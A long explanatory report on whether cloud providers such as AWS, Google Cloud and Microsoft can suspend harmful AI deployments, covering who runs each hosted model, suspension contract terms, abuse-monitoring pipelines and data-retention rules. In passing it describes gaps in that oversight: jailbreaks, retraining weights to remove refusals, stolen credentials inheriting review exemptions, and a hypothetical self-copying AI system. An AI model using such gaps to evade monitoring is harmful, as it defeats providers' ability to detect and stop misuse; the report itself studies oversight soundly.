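# Can cloud providers suspend harmful AI deployments?

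## What does a cloud provider control when it hosts an AI model?

A business that wants to run a website or an AI model can buy its own computers, or it can rent computers in a cloud provider's data centers and use them over the internet. Most widely used AI models run in such data centers, and a few very large cloud providers, called hyperscalers, own most of the chips inside them. The main hyperscalers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

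A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer must load before the model can do anything. Running the model to answer a request is called inference, and for a large model it requires specialized chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). In principle, then, a cloud provider could stop a dangerous deployment by switching off the machines or by blocking the people who use them. Suspension here means either action, whether temporary or permanent. How precisely a provider can target a suspension depends on which company runs the software between the customer and the chip, which varies by product, even for the same model.

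### Four parties and one request

Almost every use of hosted AI involves four parties. The developer trains the model, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI does with GPT. The cloud provider supplies the computers. The customer, usually a business building its own software on top of the model, holds the account with the cloud provider and pays the bill. The end user uses what the customer built, and may not know which model or cloud it runs on. One company can have several of these roles. Google develops the Gemini models and also sells cloud computing. Anthropic develops Claude and is also a very large customer of several cloud providers.

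Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers ready-to-use models from several developers. When a policyholder types a question, the insurer's software adds its own instructions and perhaps some policy documents, then sends all of this (the prompt) to a web address that belongs to AWS. According to Anthropic's technical guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS checks the request's credential and whether it permits use of that particular Claude model. AWS also limits the insurer to a quota, by default 2 million input tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). It then routes the request to whichever of its regions has capacity, or keeps it in one region if the insurer has asked for that.

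The prompt reaches servers whose chips hold Claude's weights. The chips produce the answer token by token, and it returns through the same layers to the insurer's software and the policyholder's screen, while AWS meters the traffic for billing. Google Cloud says that in its own equivalent service, prompts, answers and the model's intermediate state all pass through the serving stack, the software that feeds work to the chips. The company that operates this stack is best placed to block a single request, although its retention rules and contracts limit what it may read or keep.

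The insurer or AWS can stop a request at any of these steps. The insurer can close the policyholder's login. AWS can reject the insurer's credential, cut its quota, withdraw the model or turn off the servers. Anthropic plays no part in handling the request, because its staff have no access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock.

### Who holds the switch

Other products divide the work differently. Four arrangements cover most hosted AI.

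| Arrangement | Examples | Who runs the model | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own model | Gemini on Google Cloud | The cloud provider | The cloud provider can stop anything from one request to the whole model |
| Another developer's model, run by the cloud provider | Claude on Amazon Bedrock; Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | The cloud provider | The cloud provider can stop requests, accounts or the model; the developer has to act through the cloud provider |
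| Another developer's model, run by that developer on the cloud provider's marketplace | Claude in Microsoft Foundry; Claude Platform on AWS; Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | The developer | The developer can stop requests, accounts or the model; the cloud provider controls sign-in and billing, and the machines if they are its own |
| The customer's own weights on rented GPUs | A business running a downloaded model; OpenAI and Anthropic running their own | The customer | The customer can stop the model; the cloud provider can close the account or stop the machines |

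Claude is a good example of how a cloud provider's control can vary, because all three hyperscalers sell it and two of them sell it in two versions. On Bedrock, AWS decides which customers can use which Claude models, and its rules govern the data. A customer that wants more than 5 million input tokens a minute also needs Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic would apparently need AWS to cut off a Bedrock customer.

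AWS also sells a similarly named product, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says that Anthropic operates this service, while AWS handles authentication, access control and billing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic also sets the rate limits, and customers who sign up accept its usage policy alongside the AWS customer agreement. The service runs on AWS's machines, except that Anthropic may process requests elsewhere for workspaces created before September 18, 2026. The two products have separate capacity, and Anthropic says customers can run both and fail over from one to the other. A customer who had set up both would therefore still have access to Claude through the same AWS account if a suspension applied only to Bedrock.

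Customers of Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace, can choose Claude models "Hosted on Azure" or "Hosted on Anthropic", but Microsoft runs neither. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates, the first on Azure infrastructure and the second on its own. When Microsoft announced the Azure-hosted version, it also said that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, meaning the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Microsoft can still lock any Foundry customer out, because Azure issues the keys, supplies the web address and sends the bill. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available in the Azure-hosted version. In Foundry, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers to a limited set of customers, are available only on Anthropic's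 infrastructure.

Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Google operates the first as part of its Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) and is responsible for quotas and data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also sets the date on which each Claude model retires there, which can differ from Anthropic's own schedule. The Anthropic managed version also runs on Google Cloud, and Google provides the sign-in and the invoice, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

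A request to suspend Fable 5.2 would mean different things at different cloud providers. AWS runs the model on Bedrock and could refuse a single prompt or withdraw the model. Microsoft could revoke a customer's key or remove Claude from its catalog, but Anthropic operates the service that answers each prompt.

This has more to do with Claude than with Microsoft, which runs other developers' models itself. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, written for the older version of the Foundry portal, describes "serverless" deployments that Microsoft hosts and manages without passing customers' prompts to the developer. The same catalog lets customers load a model's weights onto dedicated virtual machines, which they rent and manage themselves. For some models, customers can also download the weights and run them outside Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft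 can't shut them off.

A cloud provider that rents out GPUs can stop the machines, but it does not operate the model running on them, so it has no ready way to refuse one prompt and answer the next. AI developers are among the biggest users of this arrangement. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. It estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 1.7 million. A provider that rents machines to Anthropic could stop Claude for everyone whose requests run on them, including legitimate businesses as well as criminals.

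### Why writers on AI governance turned to the cloud

The idea that cloud providers might police AI grew out of compute governance, the use of control over computing power ("compute") to set and enforce rules for AI. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) bases its case for this approach on four features of compute. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power, so large projects are hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can withhold them from a particular user, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies design the chips, make the equipment that produces them or own the data centers that house them.

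This reasoning works best for the largest systems, as the three authors acknowledged. Their counterexample was AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, so a specialized model with dangerous abilities might be too small to attract attention. Better algorithms and hardware also keep lowering the computing power needed for any given ability. The authors also worried that a government or company that controls access to compute can abuse that control, and they called such measures "often a blunt tool".

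Recent figures support the claim that the cloud market is concentrated. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% barely changed over the year, though Google gained three points and AWS lost three. Oracle and Alibaba follow with 4% each, SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI) has 3%, and several companies, including Anthropic and the GPU-rental specialist CoreWeave, have 2% each.

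Those shares cover every kind of cloud infrastructure, including systems unrelated to AI, such as payroll databases. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that capacity is not for rent, because Meta has no cloud division and Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers.

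Large AI developers rent from several cloud providers, so no single provider controls a developer, even in a concentrated market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic too. If one provider pulled out, the developer would lose part of its computing capacity. Several competitors would have to act together, or a government would have to force them to, for the developer to lose all of it.

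### The four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that rent out compute, as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. The paper notes that governments already use private firms in this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding, and banks do much the same to catch money launderers.

As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data against theft, and protects large deployments against attacks that could take down the many services relying on them. As a *record keeper*, it keeps high-level information about who used how much computing power, which helps investigators trace an incident to a real person or company. As a *verifier*, it checks that the customer is who it claims to be and that the system it is deploying has any license the law requires. As an *enforcer*, it limits or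 cuts off access to computing power for those who break the rules.

Suspension falls under the last role, enforcement. In the paper's examples, a provider might refuse to deploy an unlicensed model, or disable an AI system that has started copying itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues were more tentative here than elsewhere, writing that providers could serve "in some cases, even" as enforcers. Enforcement also depends on the other roles, since a provider that does not know who a customer is or what it is running has little basis for cutting it off. The comparison with airlines is weaker when the provider and the AI company are the same firm, as with Google and Gemini. The researchers wanted their rules to cover such cases, so that a company could not escape them by labeling its computing as internal, but the firm would still be checking itself.

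The proposal focused on rented hardware. In a footnote, the paper excludes services that offer pre-configured models from its definition of a compute provider, but adds that the four roles could still help if regulators wanted to cover those services. Marketplaces such as Bedrock and Foundry offer this kind of service, and a provider that itself runs the model there can do much more than switch off a machine.

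*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument to models in use. The companies that rent out training clusters also serve inference requests, so in principle they could check identities and keep records there as well. This is harder in practice because inference arrives as a large number of small requests, many of them generated by software, whereas a customer training a large model is easy to identify and stays for a long time. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at this stage and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. However, Ansari assumed for this rating that the company deploying the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium capabilities. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state-level deployer. Ansari also cites other writers' objection that a model whose weights anyone can download need not run on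 a large cloud.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is more skeptical, questioning whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, and whether providers could spot misuse from computing patterns alone. Someone using AI to look for software flaws might use a lot of inference, but perhaps no more than many legitimate customers do. This doubt applies most to rented GPUs, where billing and usage figures are much of the information the provider has, whereas a marketplace that runs the model itself also handles the prompts.

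## What can a cloud provider switch off, and what do its contracts allow?

Cloud providers built most of their off-switches for routine problems such as unpaid bills, stolen passwords and spam, and the same switches work on AI. They can stop anything from a single answer to everything running on a group of machines.

| Action | What stops, and how soon | What survives | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
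| Block one request | One answer, at once | The account, the model and all data; the user can rephrase and try again | Nobody, if the filter was right |
| Throttle | Requests above the new limit, at once | Use below the limit | Everyone who shares the customer's quota |
| Revoke a key | Software that signs in with that key, usually within minutes | Stored data and any other keys | End users of that software |
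| Block a resource, such as a stored file or one project | Access to that resource, usually within minutes | Copies elsewhere in the account | Anyone whose software depends on it |
| Suspend an account | The customer's access to everything in the account, usually within minutes | Stored weights and backups, which the customer can no longer reach | All of the customer's end users, in every region |
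| Remove a model from the catalog | New sign-ups, at once; existing use only if the provider also refuses requests | Copies on rented GPUs and on other clouds | Every customer of that model |
| Stop machines | Everything running on them, within minutes | Weights saved on disk, but not work held only in memory | Everyone whose software ran there |
| Cut network access | Traffic in and out, within minutes | The model, which may keep running | Everyone who connects through that network |

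Customers control part of the narrowest switch, the content filter. AWS sells Guardrails, a configurable filter for Bedrock. Google lets customers adjust how strictly it blocks hate speech, harassment, sexual material and dangerous content, but not child sexual abuse material or personal information. Ansari compared such filters and rated them adequate only against customers and end users with few resources. A more capable customer can run the model without the filters, and a more capable user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

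Throttling limits how much a customer can use a service, regardless of content. According to Ansari, Anthropic's platform allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest-numbered tier. Moving a customer from the highest-numbered tier to the lowest would cut its limit by almost 99%. That would severely restrict a scam that sends 200,000 personalized messages an hour, but would hardly slow someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen.

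Revoking a key works best when the customer is the victim of the abuse. The *AWS Service Terms* (AWS, 2026) allow AWS to change a customer's credentials when necessary to protect the customer's own account, for example after someone steals a key. A customer who is the abuser can create another key, so the provider has to block the account instead.

An account suspension affects much more, because one account often holds all of a company's systems. A backup in another region protects the company against a fire or a power failure, but if the backup is in the same account, the company loses access to it too. Suspension doesn't necessarily delete anything, so an innocent customer can resume work once the provider restores access. Deletion becomes a risk if the provider then ends the contract. AWS normally keeps a former customer's content for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this to customers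 whose contracts it ends for cause.

Stopping a virtual machine ends the model's work but usually leaves its weights on disk, ready to load again. Cutting the network leaves the model running but unreachable from outside, which may help investigators see what it was doing. To do this, the provider has to close every route. If a customer's private line to AWS goes down, for instance, AWS normally sends the traffic over the public internet instead. AWS also installs its own equipment in some customers' buildings, and it can remove that equipment after a breach, but only if the customer lets its staff in.

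Ansari groups several of these actions under a mechanism called the "off-switch", which covers throttling, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all have parts of it. But for AWS and Google, much of Ansari's evidence is their ordinary procedure for retiring old services, which includes advance notice and help with migration. A provider can use that procedure to withdraw a model over several months, but it is weak evidence that the provider could withdraw one within hours.

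A customer with access to a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and this may also defeat some of the checks that run alongside it. Retraining does not affect the provider's ability to close the account, which gives the off-switch an advantage over safeguards inside the model. Ansari still rated the off-switch inadequate against the most capable retrainers, but that reading was deliberately cautious and gave no credit for controls outside the model.

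### When AWS and Google can suspend a customer

A provider needs a contractual right to cut off a customer, as well as the technical means, because doing so without that right risks a lawsuit. The *AWS Customer Agreement* (AWS, 2026) lets AWS suspend a customer or any of its end users "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that their use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, could harm its systems or other customers, could expose anyone to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS can therefore act before anyone has been harmed. It can also suspend access if the customer materially breaches the agreement, fails to pay a bill or goes bankrupt.

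The October 2025 version of the *Google Cloud Terms of Service* (Google, 2025) seems to let Google suspend service immediately whenever a customer violates its acceptable-use policy. Under one clause, Google asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. But a separate clause allows immediate suspension for breaching a list of restrictions, one of which forbids any use that violates the policy. Google can also suspend service immediately to protect its own systems or other customers, to deal with a suspected intruder, or to comply with the law.

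AWS has a similar overlap. Its service terms give customers two business days to take down content that breaks the law or AWS's rules. AWS can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services, or if a government asks AWS to remove it. Even where none of these applies, AWS can still use its general right to suspend a customer immediately for a material breach, so customers of either company can't count on the grace period.

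The two companies differ more in what they promise after a suspension. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the problem is resolved, and to explain its reasons if the customer asks and the law allows it. The suspension clause in the AWS customer agreement contains neither promise. AWS may end the contract if the customer has not fixed the problem after 30 days, or immediately if the problem cannot be fixed. Google may have adopted a similar termination rule. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), produced by an automated tracker of companies' terms, by September 2026 Google had given itself the right to end a contract immediately over a breach it considers impossible to fix.

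The difference between suspending and terminating a customer can matter in court. It came up when the social network Parler sued AWS in 2021, arguing that it should have had 30 days to fix any breach. Under the current agreement, AWS must give a customer 30 days to fix an ordinary material breach before terminating on that ground, but it can suspend the customer in the meantime.

Google also accepts appeals. According to a Google help page, staff review each appeal and usually reply within two business days. When Google flags a project, it emails the owner a warning, but it may suspend the project without warning in a security emergency. According to Google's guidance for resellers of Google Cloud, resellers can also suspend their customers, for late payment for example, but must then give the customer an acceptable explanation. Google says it rarely intervenes over violations of its own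 terms.

A provider that suspends a customer by mistake may owe little in damages. Under AWS's standard customer agreement, neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or for the unavailability of the service. Any other claim generally cannot exceed what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. A business that spends $10,000 a month on those services could therefore recover at most $120,000, even if the outage cost it millions. The customer also still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension and gets no service credits. AWS still has reason to be careful, since it can lose the customer.

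Large customers can negotiate different terms. Google's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement, and Google has a master agreement for the public sector. Amazon's 2020 terms for US federal agencies are an example of what a powerful customer can obtain. AWS (2020) agreed to send written notice to the agency's contracting officer, help resolve the problem and restore access promptly afterward. It could no longer suspend access over a risk of legal liability unless that risk resulted from a security risk or from harm to AWS or its other customers. However, AWS kept the right to suspend an agency immediately. An AI developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips also has plenty of bargaining power, so the standard terms may be a poor guide to its contract.

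### Whose rules the customer has to follow

The suspension clauses depend heavily on the providers' lists of forbidden uses. Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy bans illegal activity, including terrorism and violence that can cause death or serious injury, as well as fraud, phishing, spam and the distribution of viruses. The policy also applies to AI agents, so a customer can break the rules through software that acts on its own. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) adds AI-specific bans, including on intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking and imitating people's voices without their consent. It covers other developers' models on AWS as well as Amazon's own.

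Customers are also responsible for their end users. The AWS customer agreement requires a customer that learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that user's access immediately. Google requires customers that mainly host other people's content to publish a content policy, accept complaints and remove material where appropriate. Google may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, and AWS may ask for information to check that a customer is complying. In the insurer example from the previous section, AWS could tell the insurer to close an abusive policyholder's login. It would need to suspend the whole insurer only if the insurer refused or was itself at fault.

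Customers who use a model through a cloud marketplace must follow the developer's rules as well as the cloud provider's. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the Claude models on Bedrock, and anyone who uses them accepts its commercial terms and usage policy. Customers must also cooperate when Anthropic asks for information to verify their identity and activities. AWS may run automated checks for violations of the developer's rules as well as its own, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

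Those terms also let Anthropic suspend a Bedrock customer that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, although AWS would apparently have to carry out the suspension. If a supplier such as AWS cut Anthropic off, the terms would let Anthropic suspend its own customers and owe them nothing for their losses. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to notify them and to restore service once the problem is over.

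AWS itself sells some other models on Bedrock, such as the Qwen models developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. It refers Qwen customers to the licenses published with the weights. Because AWS is both host and seller of these models, it can't rely on anyone else to police customers.

### Can a provider remove a model because the model is dangerous?

Nearly all of these rules cover what a customer or end user does. But suppose a developer sells a model through Bedrock, and testers then discover that it gives competent help with making biological weapons. No customer has asked for such help yet, and no law forbids the sale. Could AWS still remove the model?

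Acceptable-use policies are a weak basis for suspending a deployment because the model itself is dangerous. Google's policy, for instance, bans only certain uses of its services. Its ban on distributing viruses also covers "other items of a destructive or deceptive nature", which might be stretched to include a dangerous model. But the same clause lists worms, Trojan horses, corrupted files and hoaxes, so it was probably meant to cover malicious files.

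The agreement between AWS and its sellers is much more useful. The *Service Terms for AWS Marketplace Sellers* (AWS, 2026) let AWS test any product, including for security problems, and remove it "at any time and for any reason". AWS would not have to show that anyone had misused the model, or even that the model was dangerous. These are standard terms, however, and a developer as important as Anthropic may have negotiated different ones.

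Bedrock's customers could do little to stop AWS from removing a model that another company sells there. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that customers are using. But its service terms apply the marketplace rules to other companies' Bedrock models, and those rules allow AWS to drop a listing without notice. The marketplace rules override anything contrary in the customer agreement.

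Existing users are a harder case, because removing a listing might only keep out new ones. AWS can disable a product that a customer has already bought only if it reasonably determines that the product may violate a policy or a law, and the imaginary model may violate neither. AWS could also bar the developer from selling on the marketplace, which would allow it to end existing customers' use, but it must first give the developer 30 days' written notice. After that, the developer must normally keep serving existing customers for at least 90 days unless AWS cuts them off sooner. These periods are far too long for a model that can help make a weapon, though they make sense for an accounting program that AWS no longer wants to sell.

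In an emergency, AWS would probably rely on its general right to suspend any use that poses "a security risk" to a third party, since this right applies even if no one has broken the contract's terms. Lawyers could argue about whether the phrase covers biological weapons or only computer security. A model that breaks into other companies' networks would be an easier case. But AWS only has to make a reasonable determination, and its exposure to damages is small, so the ambiguity might not delay a suspension for long.

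AWS has more freedom with some AI products than with others. It can withdraw a preview (a service it has not yet fully released) at any time, which could be important for new models whose dangers nobody fully understands. It can also discontinue Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, at any time, and has to give advance notice only where practicable. It may have the least freedom with the Qwen models, because they aren't covered by the marketplace rules, which apply only to models that other companies sell. If a single model counts as an important function of Bedrock, AWS would owe customers 12 months' notice before dropping Qwen, unless an emergency, a legal requirement or another of the listed exceptions applied.

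Google's power to suspend immediately is narrower on this point. It covers threats to Google's services and infrastructure, to other customers and to their end users, but not to the wider public. If a model endangered only the wider public, Google would need another ground, such as a legal requirement or a breach of its restrictions. Google has more freedom when it withdraws a whole service. It usually gives 12 months' notice, but it can act faster to deal with "a material security risk", and it does not have to give this notice for previews.

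Google also attaches extra conditions to certain powerful models. Ansari describes an Advanced AI Safety Addendum that covers Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and recent versions of Claude Opus, and includes procedures for consent and revocation. The addendum applies to everyone who uses one of these models, whatever their purpose, so it comes closer than the other terms discussed here to treating a model as dangerous in itself.

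When a customer runs a model on rented GPUs, AWS has no listing to remove. The weights are the customer's own content, and AWS can demand that a customer take down content only if it breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates the agreement, not simply because it is dangerous. AWS would again have to argue that the customer's use poses a security risk to others. If that argument failed, AWS could still end the contract without giving a reason, but only after 30 days' notice, during which the customer could copy the weights and look for another provider.

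These contracts therefore allow AWS, and probably Google, to remove a dangerous model, but none of these clauses requires them to do so. By contrast, both companies commit to closing the accounts of repeat copyright infringers in appropriate circumstances, and Google says it does this to keep its protection from liability under US law.

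## How do model marketplaces detect abuse?

A cloud provider that runs a model handles every prompt and every answer, so it can look for abuse in both. Content filters check for abuse while the customer waits and can block an answer. Abuse monitoring is slower and broader. It combines automated and human checks to find customers who repeatedly seek forbidden help, and the provider can then suspend their accounts.

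Monitoring works better when the provider has records to examine. But many businesses ask for zero data retention because their prompts contain medical files, legal advice or unpublished financial results. Under this arrangement, the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs after answering a request. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review it a week later, when other requests have made it look suspicious. Retention rules differ between Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry, and also depend on the model and the customer's contract.

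### From a flag to a suspension

Microsoft describes its process in the most detail. The process covers the models Microsoft sells and runs itself on Foundry, including OpenAI's. According to Microsoft, classifiers (models trained to sort text or images into categories) first label prompts and outputs by type of harm and severity. Other software then scores the customer's behavior over time. A customer who sends a lot of seriously harmful material, or who keeps trying jailbreaks, gets a higher score than one whose prompts occasionally trigger a filter.

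Microsoft may then pull a sample of the flagged material for review. By default, another AI model reviews it and stores nothing. Microsoft employees review the material when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. They can open only material that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees work there too.

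If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or to fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

The email goes to the account holder, who may have done nothing wrong. If the insurer from the earlier sections ran its claims assistant on Foundry, and a few policyholders used it to plan staged car accidents, the insurer would get the warning and have to find them. To help with this, Microsoft offers customers a tool that scores each end user's risk of abuse from 0 to 1. Microsoft advises customers to check that a user is abusive before throttling or suspending them.

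Google follows a similar sequence for most models on its platform. Its classifiers look for suspicious activity, and if a case needs investigation, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Employees may read the flagged prompts and contact the customer. If that doesn't resolve the matter, Google may suspend the customer from the Agent Platform or from Google Cloud services generally. The logs don't include the model's answers, so reviewers can't see from them whether the model helped.

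AWS keeps less data, and for most Bedrock models it stores nothing for abuse detection. Its staff normally have no access to what customers send through Bedrock. If its automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask how it uses Bedrock. It may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply, so a company that did nothing wrong could lose access if nobody reads email sent to the address on its account.

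AWS makes an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. It may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. It also makes exceptions for some models. For OpenAI's models, except those with downloadable weights, AWS runs further automated checks on traffic that its classifiers flag and keeps that traffic for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Fable models, it keeps all traffic.

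### Who can avoid review

The rules below were in force in autumn 2026, except possibly the 30-day period for Microsoft's own models. That figure comes from an answer on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), and Microsoft's main documents include no figure. "Advanced AI" is Google's label for certain powerful models from other developers.

| Service and models | What the company stores | For how long | Who reviews it | Who may opt out | Who is exempt by default |
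|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: most models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | Not applicable | Software, as requests arrive | No need | Everyone |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's models without downloadable weights | Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Software | Eligible customers, on request | Nobody |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Software, then AWS staff if flagged | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nobody |
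| Google: most models | Prompts under investigation | Up to 90 days | Software, then Google staff | No current procedure listed | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and outputs, inside the customer's own environment | Up to 30 days | Software, then Google staff if flagged | No current procedure listed | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
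| Google: "Advanced AI", such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Google's and the developer's software, then Google staff | Approved projects, if the developer offers it | Nobody |
| Foundry: models Microsoft sells, such as OpenAI's | Flagged material set aside for human review | Up to 30 days | AI models, then Microsoft staff if needed | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program | Nobody |
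| Foundry: Claude Fable, which Anthropic runs | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Anthropic's software, then approved reviewers if flagged | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nobody |

Several of these exemptions depend on the customer's commercial relationship with the provider. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a signed contract that replaces the online terms, are exempt from standard prompt logging without having to apply. In August 2026, Google Cloud offered other customers a form for requesting an exception, but its November description of standard monitoring no longer mentions one. Google Cloud has also lengthened the storage period for these logs, which was up to 30 days in 2025.

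A company with a signed contract is probably easier to identify and sue than someone who opened an account with a credit card, so trusting it more makes some sense. But a criminal who steals the company's credentials gets the same exemption.

Customers can apply to Microsoft for "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft stops storing their prompts for human review but continues automated checks. Microsoft considers requests only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program, and it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. If the automated checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

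It doesn't say how much less accurate. None of the three companies' descriptions of abuse monitoring gives the classifiers' error rates or says how many prompts were flagged or how many customers were suspended, so outsiders can't tell whether these systems catch most abusers or very few.

Error rates matter because abuse is presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is abusive, and that a classifier catches 90% of abusive requests but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 90 abusive ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A provider that suspended customers on a single flag would then be wrong more than 99% of the time, so providers have good reason to look for repeated behavior and review flags before acting on them.

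### Stricter rules for the most capable models

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required every cloud that sells its most powerful models, including Bedrock, Google and Foundry, to keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. The same requirement applies when customers buy the models directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to models that are much more capable than earlier ones and could do more damage if misused. So far these are Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models.

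The dispute on Bedrock was about who would see those records. When Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, AWS told customers that they had to opt into data sharing to use it, and that Anthropic required human review and 30 days' retention. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, a guide for Bedrock customers, Fable 5 worked only with the setting that let AWS share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Bedrock had previously kept such data from model developers. Anthropic had AWS withdraw the model three days after launch for unrelated reasons, which a later section covers.

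By November, AWS had taken over the human review. The newer version of AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps Fable prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review them, and that it does not share them with Anthropic. Customers still have to agree to this in advance, by choosing one of four settings, or "modes". AWS ranks these from least to most permissive:

| The customer's mode | What the customer permits | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
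|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | No storage | Blocked | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| `default` | Whatever storage the model normally requires, without human review | Blocked | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| `aws_review` | Storage, and review by AWS staff | Runs; AWS stores everything for up to 30 days | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| `provider_data_share` | Sharing with the developer (a leftover from June, which AWS no longer uses) | Runs, exactly as under `aws_review` | Runs; AWS stores nothing |

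Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock refuses requests from customers whose mode ranks below it. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, while Opus 4.8 accepts `none`. If the insurer has set its account to `none`, its requests to Fable 5 return an error and its requests to Opus 4.8 go through.

The insurer could then set a single project to `aws_review`, which overrides the account's setting for that project. Fable 5 would run there, and AWS would keep a record of its use. AWS would still keep no record of Opus 4.8's use, even in the same project, because a mode only limits what the customer will accept and doesn't make AWS store more than the model requires. The insurer's security staff can also forbid every mode except `none` across the company, in which case nobody there can use Fable 5 unless AWS grants an exemption.

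Google uses a contract for the same purpose. A customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project in which it wants to use an "Advanced AI" model. By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account and to review them with software or, where necessary, human staff. This overrides any earlier opt-out, including one in a Master Agreement. Google must give 30 days' notice before it applies the "Advanced AI" label to a generally available model, and resellers must impose equivalent terms on most of their customers.

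Published accounts differ on how long Google keeps this data because Google changed the limit. Google Cloud set the limit at 60 days in the version dated May 27, 2026, and cut it to 30 in the version dated July 30. Google's August and November descriptions of its monitoring also give 30 days. Ansari reports 60 days in a September paper, but relied on documentation saved in May.

By November, Google had extended the label beyond Anthropic's models to four families of OpenAI models (Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna). It also applies the addendum to recent Opus and Sonnet models, but only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google currently reserves more power to inspect the use of its competitors' most capable models than of its own. Its separate terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) let it log all prompts and outputs and analyze usage patterns, but it keeps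 the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff can't read them if the customer has a Master Agreement.

It is less clear whether Anthropic can see Fable data on Google Cloud. In its November description, Google still tells Fable 5 customers that they must allow sharing with Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both may be true, since Anthropic's software could examine the data there, and Google says that both it and developers run automated tools on the logs. But Google's instruction names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could also be left over from June.

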